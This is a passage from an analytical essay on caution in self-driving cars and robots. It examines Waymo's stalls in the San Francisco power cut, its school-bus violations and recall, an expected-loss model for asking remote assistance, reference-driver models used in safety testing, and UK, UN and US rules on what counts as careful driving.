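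Some research systems already do parts of this. Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues (2021) presented MetaCOG, a model that learns how reliable an object detector is and uses this to make the detector's results more robust. *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation* (Rodrigues de Campos, Knauss and colleagues) describes a system that estimates how well a vehicle's automation is working now and will work in the near future. The system uses the vehicle's internal measurements and features of its surroundings, such as the shape of the lane. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "machine self-confidence" for a system's assessment of its own competence at a task.

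Cooke and colleagues call their proposal a hypothesis because nobody yet has well-calibrated models of this kind that work on full driving scenes. In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke adapt an established experiment to study whether AI systems can monitor their own uncertainty. A similar experiment could test whether a car's confidence falls when its predictions get worse.

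I think the riskiest part of the proposal is letting high confidence make the car less cautious. Suppose an overconfident predictor puts the chance of a collision at 0.1% when it is really 1%, and the monitor wrongly reports that the street is familiar. The car would switch from CVaR to average cost while its estimate of the collision risk was ten times too low. Designers could avoid this by using confidence only to add caution, so that the car slows down when confidence is low but never exceeds the limit set by what its sensors can detect, however high confidence is.

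Communication brings another problem, because the car and the people around it keep adjusting to each other. A pedestrian's hesitation can slow the car, which can make her hesitate longer. Cooke and colleagues warn that these adjustments can continue without settling, and suggest that clear signals of the car's confidence could help prevent this.

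## When caution causes harm: stopping, hesitating and asking for help

A car and a pedestrian who each wait for the other do little harm on an empty street, but on a busy one they hold up the traffic behind the car, perhaps including an ambulance. Safety filters and the monitors that trigger a fallback usually respond to uncertainty by slowing or stopping the machine, which helps only if the machine stops somewhere safe.

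A machine can still be in danger, or do harm, after it stops. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger until it moves off the tracks. A robot arm that stops while pressing a worker's hand against a table may keep pressing.

### Braking for nothing

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), one 15 metres behind the other. The front car, which is driverless, mistakes a plastic bag for an animal and brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 7 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 10 m/s (23 mph). If the driverless car had slowed at 3 m/s² instead, the same response from the driver behind would have kept the cars at least about 9 metres apart.

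If a car brakes for a false alarm and is hit from behind, the driver behind is to blame under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for following too closely, but the collision wouldn't have happened without the false alarm. Ignoring alarms is dangerous too, as the Uber test car's one-second delay before hard braking shows.

Rear-end collisions, which critics sometimes cite as evidence that driverless cars hesitate too much, can have other causes. People also run into human-driven cars at red lights and in queues. To tell whether caution was the cause, a researcher would need more than the number of collisions. They would need to know how often the driverless car braked with nothing in its way, how closely other drivers were following, and how often human-driven cars were hit from behind on the same roads.

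### The frozen robot

A robot can also stop because its planner finds no permitted way to move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010.

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along one wall of a corridor 4 metres wide. A woman walking towards it down the middle will reach it in 2 seconds. She could drift sideways at up to 1 m/s, so by then she could be anywhere across the corridor's width. A planner that avoids every place she could be finds no way past her and stops the robot.

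Limiting the probability of a collision delays this problem but doesn't remove it. If ten people move independently and each has a 2% chance of being in the robot's way, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will be. Wang and colleagues' simulated robot nearly always got stuck at its strictest risk setting.

Planners also tend to treat standing still as safe, although the woman in the corridor could walk into a stationary robot. If the planner used the same prediction to score stopping as it uses to score every other movement, stopping might not get the best score.

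Better predictions can't always get a robot through a crowd. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a crowd in which no gap is wider than 50. Even if the robot could perfectly forecast where these people would walk if it weren't there, it would find no way through. People get through such crowds because others make room. If the two people beside a 50-centimetre gap each move 10 centimetres apart, it widens to 70.

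Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the planner can account for people making room. But someone looking at a phone, or a child who hasn't noticed the robot, may not move. The robot can reduce this danger by entering the gap slowly, keeping room to stop, and continuing only if people move. This still relies on people giving way to a machine, which they may resent or be unable to do.

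The robot can also plan for what it will learn. After 1 second, the robot in the corridor will know whether the woman has drifted towards its wall. If she is still in the middle, she can drift only 1 metre further before they pass, leaving about 75 centimetres between her body and the wall. So the robot can go forward for 1 second and then decide whether to continue, provided it can still stop in time. The first planner froze because it planned as if the robot had to choose its whole path immediately.

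Contingency planning works the same way. A machine can also move to gather information, as when Engström and colleagues' simulated driver moved left to see past a parked vehicle. But this reply fails if the missing information never arrives, for example when the machine asks a person and nobody answers.

### A safe state on a live junction

A failing automated vehicle should reach a safe state called the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 4 system has to reach this state without human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when alerted.

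This definition doesn't specify how low the risk has to be. A car parked at the kerb clearly qualifies, and on a lenient reading so does a car standing in a traffic lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the concept. He argues that a car waiting for remote assistance is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

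When traffic is moving through a junction, the safest place for a car to stop is usually outside it. A car that hasn't entered can wait at the line for a short time, then turn off or pull over if it still can't go on. A car already in the middle should normally finish crossing slowly and stop beyond the junction, because stopping in the middle can block several streets at once and crossing traffic may hit the car. This means driving a little further despite the uncertainty that triggered the stop. If the car's sensors have failed completely, stopping where it is may be its best option.

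How long the car expects to wait also matters. Suppose crossing slowly carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and standing in the junction adds a 1 in 20,000 chance every minute. Waiting is safer only if help comes in under 2 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo and the city both give this date in their regulatory filings. Other accounts give later dates, possibly because the outage and the stopped cars continued in places on later days.

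Waymo's cars should treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) describes the company's side of the day in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The city's side comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

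- **12:00 p.m.** Waymo detects some dark signals, but its cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters reach the electrical substation where the outage began. They have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic so that more units can arrive.
- **3:00 p.m.** Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5:00 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers take longer.
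- **5:14 p.m.** The city sends out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car stops on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.** The city sends firefighters to a burning building. The first unit arrives within 4 minutes, but a Waymo car blocks another.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its ride service.
- **6:00–8:00 p.m.** The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

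Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The requests had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood still while they waited for a response.

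A precaution that works for one car can fail when hundreds of cars need it at once. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request for help, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 5 minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars also block one another, which can lead to more requests.

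Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested other possible causes. Wireless connections might have failed, the cars might have rejected the agents' proposals, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did knock out cellular networks. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check how much of the delay came from too few agents. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority.

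Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can also tell its cars that a region has lost power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director who told the hearing that cars with this information don't need to request help at them. The information is useful because when a car detects no light, the light may be off or the cameras may have missed it, and a known power cut makes the first explanation much more likely.

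But cars may need help with a different problem in the next emergency, such as rubble in the road after an earthquake. Hundreds could request help at the same time, and the cellular network could also be down. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to hold exercises with city agencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

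### How much of the disruption came from caution?

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of 2 minutes or more. (Waymo's figure is for stops, and one car can stop several times, whereas SFCTA writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.) After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car.

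These figures don't measure how often caution held up traffic. Waymo points out that they include stops caused by congestion, other drivers and ordinary delays, and that some cars classed as needing assistance may not have needed it. The 63 retrievals also include cars parked out of the flow of traffic.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, probably mostly on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four.

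The rise from six reports to 42 reflects the effects of both the cars and the power cut. Emergency calls also rose by about 40%, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. But the city thinks its count is much too low, because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

The ambulance is the clearest case of harm, since the city's records link its delay directly to a stationary Waymo car, but they don't show why the car had stopped. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably wasn't the cause. Isolating the effect of caution would require the cars' logs, with the reason for each stop, and a record of how human drivers got through the same junctions. Waymo claims confidentiality for its detailed reports on stops, so the city can't see even when and where the stops happened.

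### School buses and the December recall

In San Francisco, cars waited too long. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses that were loading or unloading children, but then drove on too soon.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's first investigation on 17 October, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

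Waymo's software is designed to avoid holding up public buses and school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December. This feature led to the defect after a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to get out of the way.

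A rule against obstructing others had therefore overridden a rule to remain stopped. Designers could repeat this mistake if they try to prevent jams like San Francisco's by giving cars a general reason to keep moving. Waymo changed its software so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over remaining stopped near a school bus with active signals. It installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The report lists 12 citations and no collisions.

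Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop operating at pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to the vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what criterion a company should use to decide when to suspend operations once it has proof that its cars are breaking the law.

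### The wrong answer in Austin

Violations continued after the software update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

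The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

The car was at first more careful than the drivers around it, but asking for help made the result worse. This failure appears to differ from the one in the recall, because the car drove on after an agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't include what the agent could see or why the agent answered no. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about companies' use of remote operators.

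Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. A recall query examines whether a recall fixed the problem, and this one covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy.

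Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of progress, but a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known case in Waymo's recall report.

### When a question is worth asking

A car should ask for help when asking has a lower expected loss than its best choice without help. The expected loss from asking has to include the delay and the chance that the answer is wrong.

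Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus and gives a probability $p$ that the bus is loading children. It can drive on, wait until the bus leaves, or ask an agent and obey the answer. Let $L$ be the expected harm from passing a bus that is loading, $W$ the cost of waiting for one that isn't, and $D$ the cost of the delay before an answer. The agent wrongly says "No" with probability $m$ when the bus is loading, and wrongly says "Yes" with probability $f$ when it isn't. The expected losses are

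$$\text{drive on} = pL, \qquad \text{wait} = (1-p)W,$$

$$\text{ask} = pmL + (1-p)\big[(1-f)D + fW\big].$$

Waiting for a bus that is loading counts as no loss, because the car is supposed to wait.

On the scale the two engineers used, a second of delay counts as 1 and hitting a child as 10 million. If passing a loading bus carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, $L$ is 10 million divided by 10,000, or 1,000. Suppose a needless wait lasts 2 minutes, getting an answer takes 15 seconds, and the agent is wrong 2% of the time either way.

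| Chance that the bus is loading | Drive on | Wait | Ask and obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 17 |
| 90% | 900 | 12 | 20 |

When the car estimates that the bus probably isn't loading, asking for help is by far the best choice. But if the answer takes longer than about 109 seconds, driving on has a lower expected loss. A company that plans for 15-second answers therefore needs another response ready for when a longer queue delays them.

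When the car is 90% sure the bus is loading, it does better to wait without asking. Even if the answer came instantly, the 2% chance of a wrong "No" would add 18 to the expected loss, more than the 12 from waiting.

The problem lies in obeying the answer. A car could instead treat it as evidence and combine it with what its sensors have already detected. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading falls from 90% to

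$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%.$$

Driving on would then have an expected loss of about 155, compared with about 101 for waiting, so the car should wait. The Austin car's confidence level isn't public, but if it had strong evidence of flashing lights and stop arms, a single "No" shouldn't have been enough to make it drive on.

Requiring two agents to say "No" would also help. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that both were wrong about a loading bus would be 0.04%, and the expected loss from asking would fall to about 2, assuming the second answer added no delay. But two agents watching the same unclear video could easily make the same mistake, and each request would take twice as much agent time, making a backlog more likely in a power cut.

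## Testing whether a machine was cautious enough

The Austin car should have stayed where it was, because Texas law forbids passing a school bus that is loading children. The Santa Monica collision is harder to judge. The car was below the speed limit and braked quickly, yet NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

There are three main ways to define "cautious enough". A standard can require a machine to obey stated rules, do at least as well as a reference human driver, or keep its fleet's total harm below a target.

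### Three definitions on the school street

Stated rules are the easiest to check, because the car's log shows whether it broke a speed limit or came too close to another vehicle. But a car could pass the Santa Monica queue, just beyond the 15 mph zone, at 25 mph without breaking the posted limit. If the lower limit applied at all hours, a car doing 16 mph inside the zone at 3 a.m. would fail the test even if nobody was nearby.

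California also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the visibility and traffic. That rule could cover the queue, but it doesn't give a speed, so whoever applies it has to imagine what a sensible driver would have done.

A reference driver is a computer model of that imagined person. Testers place the model in the same situation as the machine and compare the results. But if the model starts at the speed the machine chose, the machine can pass even after a reckless approach, such as driving past the queue at 25 mph.

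A harm target can cover dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but a fleet can meet the target despite a dangerous habit. Suppose a fleet injures 5 pedestrians a year over a distance in which human drivers would injure 66. If it then stops slowing down for school queues and injures 6 more children a year, its new total of 11 is still 83% below the human figure, so it would easily meet a target of halving injuries.

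### How to build a reference driver

Waymo's model, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), when someone else starts a conflict, Waymo's software has to do at least as well as the model at avoiding collisions overall and at avoiding those that cause injuries.

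The model's response time depends on how suddenly the conflict develops:

$$T = a + b\,r.$$

Here $r$ is the ramp-up time, roughly how long the evidence of a conflict takes to build up. Waymo fitted the line to the responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. If $a$ were 0.3 seconds and $b$ were 1, the model would respond in 0.7 seconds to a child whose movement became obvious within 0.4 seconds. It would take 2.3 seconds to respond to a car that drifted across the road over 2 seconds. (These values are only for illustration.)

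Lowering $a$ makes the model faster in every conflict, which is similar to choosing a quicker percentile of human drivers. Someone therefore has to choose how strict the test should be.

Once the NIEON model responds, its braking force rises at a constant rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. NIEON can also steer to avoid a collision.

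In a 2022 Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This suggests NIEON is a fairly demanding benchmark, but the sample leaves out human drivers who avoided similar collisions.

UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping on motorways, uses reference drivers to separate collisions that a car should prevent from those that nobody could. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes the regulation as making this distinction "based on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver". The driver models cover three events: another car cuts in, the car in front brakes, or the car in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle.

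*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, notes that the regulation provides two models. The first is based largely on Japanese research and works in fixed steps:

| Step when another car cuts in | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | When the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Japanese research |
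| Assess the risk | 0.4 s | Japanese research |
| Begin to brake | 0.75 s | Common data in Japan |
| Reach full braking of 7.6 m/s² | 0.6 s | Japanese and NHTSA experiments |

The driver in the model therefore starts braking 1.15 seconds after noticing a danger, and needs about 14.7 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 7.7 metres from 10 mph. The regulation doesn't apply this model to pedestrians, but the figures show how much a skilled driver's stopping distance depends on the speed they chose beforehand.

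The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which represents a more defensive driver. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes it as anticipating an emergency and braking early and comfortably to avoid braking harshly later. A driver who brakes early can prevent some crashes that a driver who waits cannot, so the choice of model affects which crashes count as preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the results also depend on the test criteria and the quantities testers use to describe each scenario.

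### The speed at which the comparison starts

The main objection to these comparisons is that a model started at the machine's own speed tests only how well the machine reacts. It can't show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Three imaginary cars passing the Santa Monica queue, on the braking assumptions used earlier, show how misleading the result can be:

| Car | Its impact speed | Model's impact speed from the same start | Result |
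|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, Waymo's braking | 19 mph | 23 mph | Pass |
| 17 mph, Waymo's braking | 6 mph | 14 mph | Pass |
| 10 mph, brakes slightly later than the model | 5 mph | 3 mph | Fail |

The third car is the only one to fail, although it hits the child at the lowest speed.

The comparison depends on how fast a careful driver would have passed the queue, and the result can reverse if the modelled human's speed is allowed to differ from the car's. By Waymo's figures, a modelled human approaching at less than about 11 mph would have hit the girl at less than 6 mph. Waymo's car did better than an attentive driver who passed the queue at 17 mph, but would have done worse than one who passed it at 10 mph.

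Waymo designed its test to cover only responses, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* says that the company combines this "responder-only" method with acceptance criteria from other methods. That is a good reason not to reject the test for leaving out approach speed. But passing it doesn't show that the vehicle approached carefully, and Waymo's statement about Santa Monica used a comparison of this kind as evidence of a safety benefit.

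Starting both drivers at the same speed also has a practical purpose, because a driver who chooses a different speed reaches the danger at a different moment and may avoid it by luck. *OnCue* (2026) ran 882 simulated tests in which a hidden road user came into view, changing only how much time the car had to respond. In 29 situations with cyclists, one planner avoided a collision when it had 1 second to respond but collided when it had 3 seconds.

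In the 1-second tests of those situations, the planner was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist came into view, so it could pass before the cyclist arrived. In the 104 situations where it collided at either response time, it was only about 0.15 seconds ahead. *OnCue* therefore reports whether the car braked and responded safely, as well as whether it collided. A fair test of approach speed would similarly need the child to run out at many different moments, so that neither driver benefits from arriving early or late.

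Some driver models choose a speed before anything happens. Engström and colleagues' simulated driver slowed for a parked vehicle when it estimated a 20% chance that a pedestrian would step out. The Fuzzy Safety Model leaves room in case a vehicle ahead brakes. Regulation 157 also sets minimum following distances. In the 2021 text reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, these rise from 2 metres at 7.2 km/h to 26.7 metres at 60 km/h.

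None of these gives a reference speed for a school queue. Engström and colleagues chose their 20% rather than measuring it, and the distances for following another vehicle apply only when that vehicle is visible. Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid a pedestrian, but the specific test has the pedestrian cross in full view at no more than 5 km/h.

Researchers could measure the missing speed by recording attentive, law-abiding drivers as they pass queues outside schools at drop-off time, but they would still have to decide which of those drivers to count as careful. If the median speed were 14 mph, Waymo's figures suggest that the median driver would have hit the girl at about 10 mph, so the Santa Monica car would compare well with that driver. If the slowest tenth passed at 9 mph, they would have stopped in time, and the car would compare badly with them.

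### Grading caution when nobody crashes

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect overall driving quality. They propose a framework that could assess both single scenarios and overall behaviour, before and after a car goes into service.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades caution separately from collisions. It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, by having another vehicle cut in front of it. The system passed because it had no collisions in 108 runs. (If the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2.7%.)

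The assessment then placed each run in one of five categories, using two different measures:

| Category | By shortest time to collision | By smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2 | 3 |
| Assertive | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | 6 | 36 |
| Conservative | 1 | 34 |
| Ultra-conservative | 98 | 20 |

The same driving was ultra-conservative in 91% of runs by one measure and 19% by the other. Both measures may be right, because a car can slow enough to stop closing on the vehicle in front while still being quite near it. A regulator that asked for a "conservative" grade would therefore have to specify the measure.

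Both runs rated aggressive based on time to collision began with the two vehicles already overlapping lengthwise. The system did not control that starting position, so the rating partly reflects the test setup rather than the system's caution. The gap measure also depended on how far apart the vehicles started.

Regulators can use similar measures on real roads to look for risky behaviour before it causes a crash. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded human driving. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash would rate as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

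Those results are useful for finding patterns across a fleet, but following distance and time to collision can only be measured when another road user is in view. A car that passed 100 school queues at 25 mph without meeting a child could have a perfect record on both.

### The law in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both a reference driver and a harm target. It requires the government to write safety principles meant to keep automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without the vehicles.

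The safety principles were still a draft when the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation opened in June. The consultation proposes a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, rather than a higher one. It was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The ten draft principles add explicit rules to the Act's two tests. Vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code (principle 1), "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively" (principle 3), and adapt their driving to the conditions and keep safe margins (principle 4). A car that reacted quickly but approached a queue of schoolchildren too fast could therefore fall short of the standard, even though the draft doesn't set a speed.

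British law already judges human drivers this way. Careless driving is driving that "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver", which can include driving too fast before any hazard appears. The UK government says this standard is higher than an average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Critics thought it was too low for machines that don't get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and one respondent warned that overcautious cars could provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

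The government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to produce reliable statistics, suitable benchmarks vary between roads, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is in use. It will still monitor outcomes each year. Under the sixth principle, vehicles should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which addresses the case where a fleet's good overall record hides injuries to children.

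Under the tenth principle, makers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should choose drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. For the school street, they should compare the vehicle with people driving past schools at drop-off time, not with drivers in general.

### The UN regulation and the US position

A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules include a UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation. The UN regulation, as quoted in the UK consultation, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

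The draft, numbered 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that makers have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures.

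Makers will also have some freedom in how they define the careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which they should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or both, and no approach is presumed to be better than another. GlobalAutoRegs reported that a vote was expected in March 2027.

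This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover both motorway lorries and city taxis, but it also lets one maker compare only reactions while another includes approach speed. The authority assessing the safety case would have to notice the difference and ask the first maker for evidence of how its vehicles behave before a conflict begins.

The US has no equivalent national standard. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which don't define careful driving by an automated system. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It could have done so over the school buses if Waymo had not issued a recall itself. When NHTSA asked about "appropriate caution", it didn't specify a reference driver or a speed.

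NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency invited comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027 on possible chapters covering safety cases, remote assistance and the driving skills a system should have.

### Stating assumptions and looking for unknown hazards

Two engineering standards deal with what a maker assumes about the street. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that models such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) need about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour. These include how fast people may move, how hard they may brake or accelerate, and how long they take to respond.

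IEEE 2846 doesn't set the values. On the school street, the speed a planner assumes for hidden people can determine whether the car may pass the parked cars at all. If the maker states that speed, outsiders can ask whether it is reasonable for children, but the maker could follow the standard and still choose a speed too low.

ISO 21448, also published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as its maker intended but fail to detect a child against low sun. Under the standard, makers should identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from them, and define how much risk may remain.

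Test scenarios can be divided by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. A child behind a parked van is a known hazard, so the maker can test for it directly. For unknown hazards, the maker needs evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, using methods such as long road trials, randomised simulation and monitoring after release.

Gathering that evidence only by driving on roads is slow and dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that its cars hit fewer than one child per million passes by rows of parked cars, a maker needs about 3 million passes without a collision. The fleet of 3,000 cars described earlier would take about 100 school days to make them, and if the true rate were one in a million, it would hit three children on average. Simulation avoids that harm, but it may leave out hazards that the maker didn't think of.

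### What fleet crash rates show

The UK consultation cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

The consultation doesn't give confidence intervals for these figures, but simple examples show how wide they could be. If a 92% reduction came from 3 pedestrian crashes where human drivers would have had 37.5, the 95% interval would run from about 77% to 98%. If an 82% reduction came from 4 cyclist crashes instead of 22, it would run from about 53% to 95%. (These counts are illustrative, and the intervals ignore uncertainty in the human figures.)

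A separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data that Waymo provided, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's fleet had fewer crashes than human drivers on average. But they come from one company in American cities, and the crash figures stop a year before the collision in Santa Monica.

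Comparisons with the average human driver are weaker evidence about the legal standard, because a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one. A fleet could do much better than average because it avoids crashes caused by drunk drivers or drivers looking at their phones, even if it is no more careful than other drivers near schools.

Crash rates per mile also leave out how often a car meets a particular danger. Two fleets could each drive a million miles, one mostly on wide roads at night and the other past schools at drop-off time. To judge whether cars approach school queues slowly enough, researchers would need to count the passes and record the speed of each.

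Even then, getting an answer could take years. Suppose cars hit two children per million passes at 17 mph and one per million at 10 mph. A study would need about 24 million passes at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. At 5.7 million passes a year, the 3,000-car fleet would take more than eight years, and the maker would probably change the cars' software many times in that period.

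Such a study would compare the two speeds across many queues. It wouldn't show whether 17 mph was right beside five particular vehicles on 24th Street, since that depends on what information about them was available to the car before the girl appeared. The planned and predicted paths that NHTSA requested from Waymo could help answer that question if investigators also decide how a careful driver would have approached the queue.
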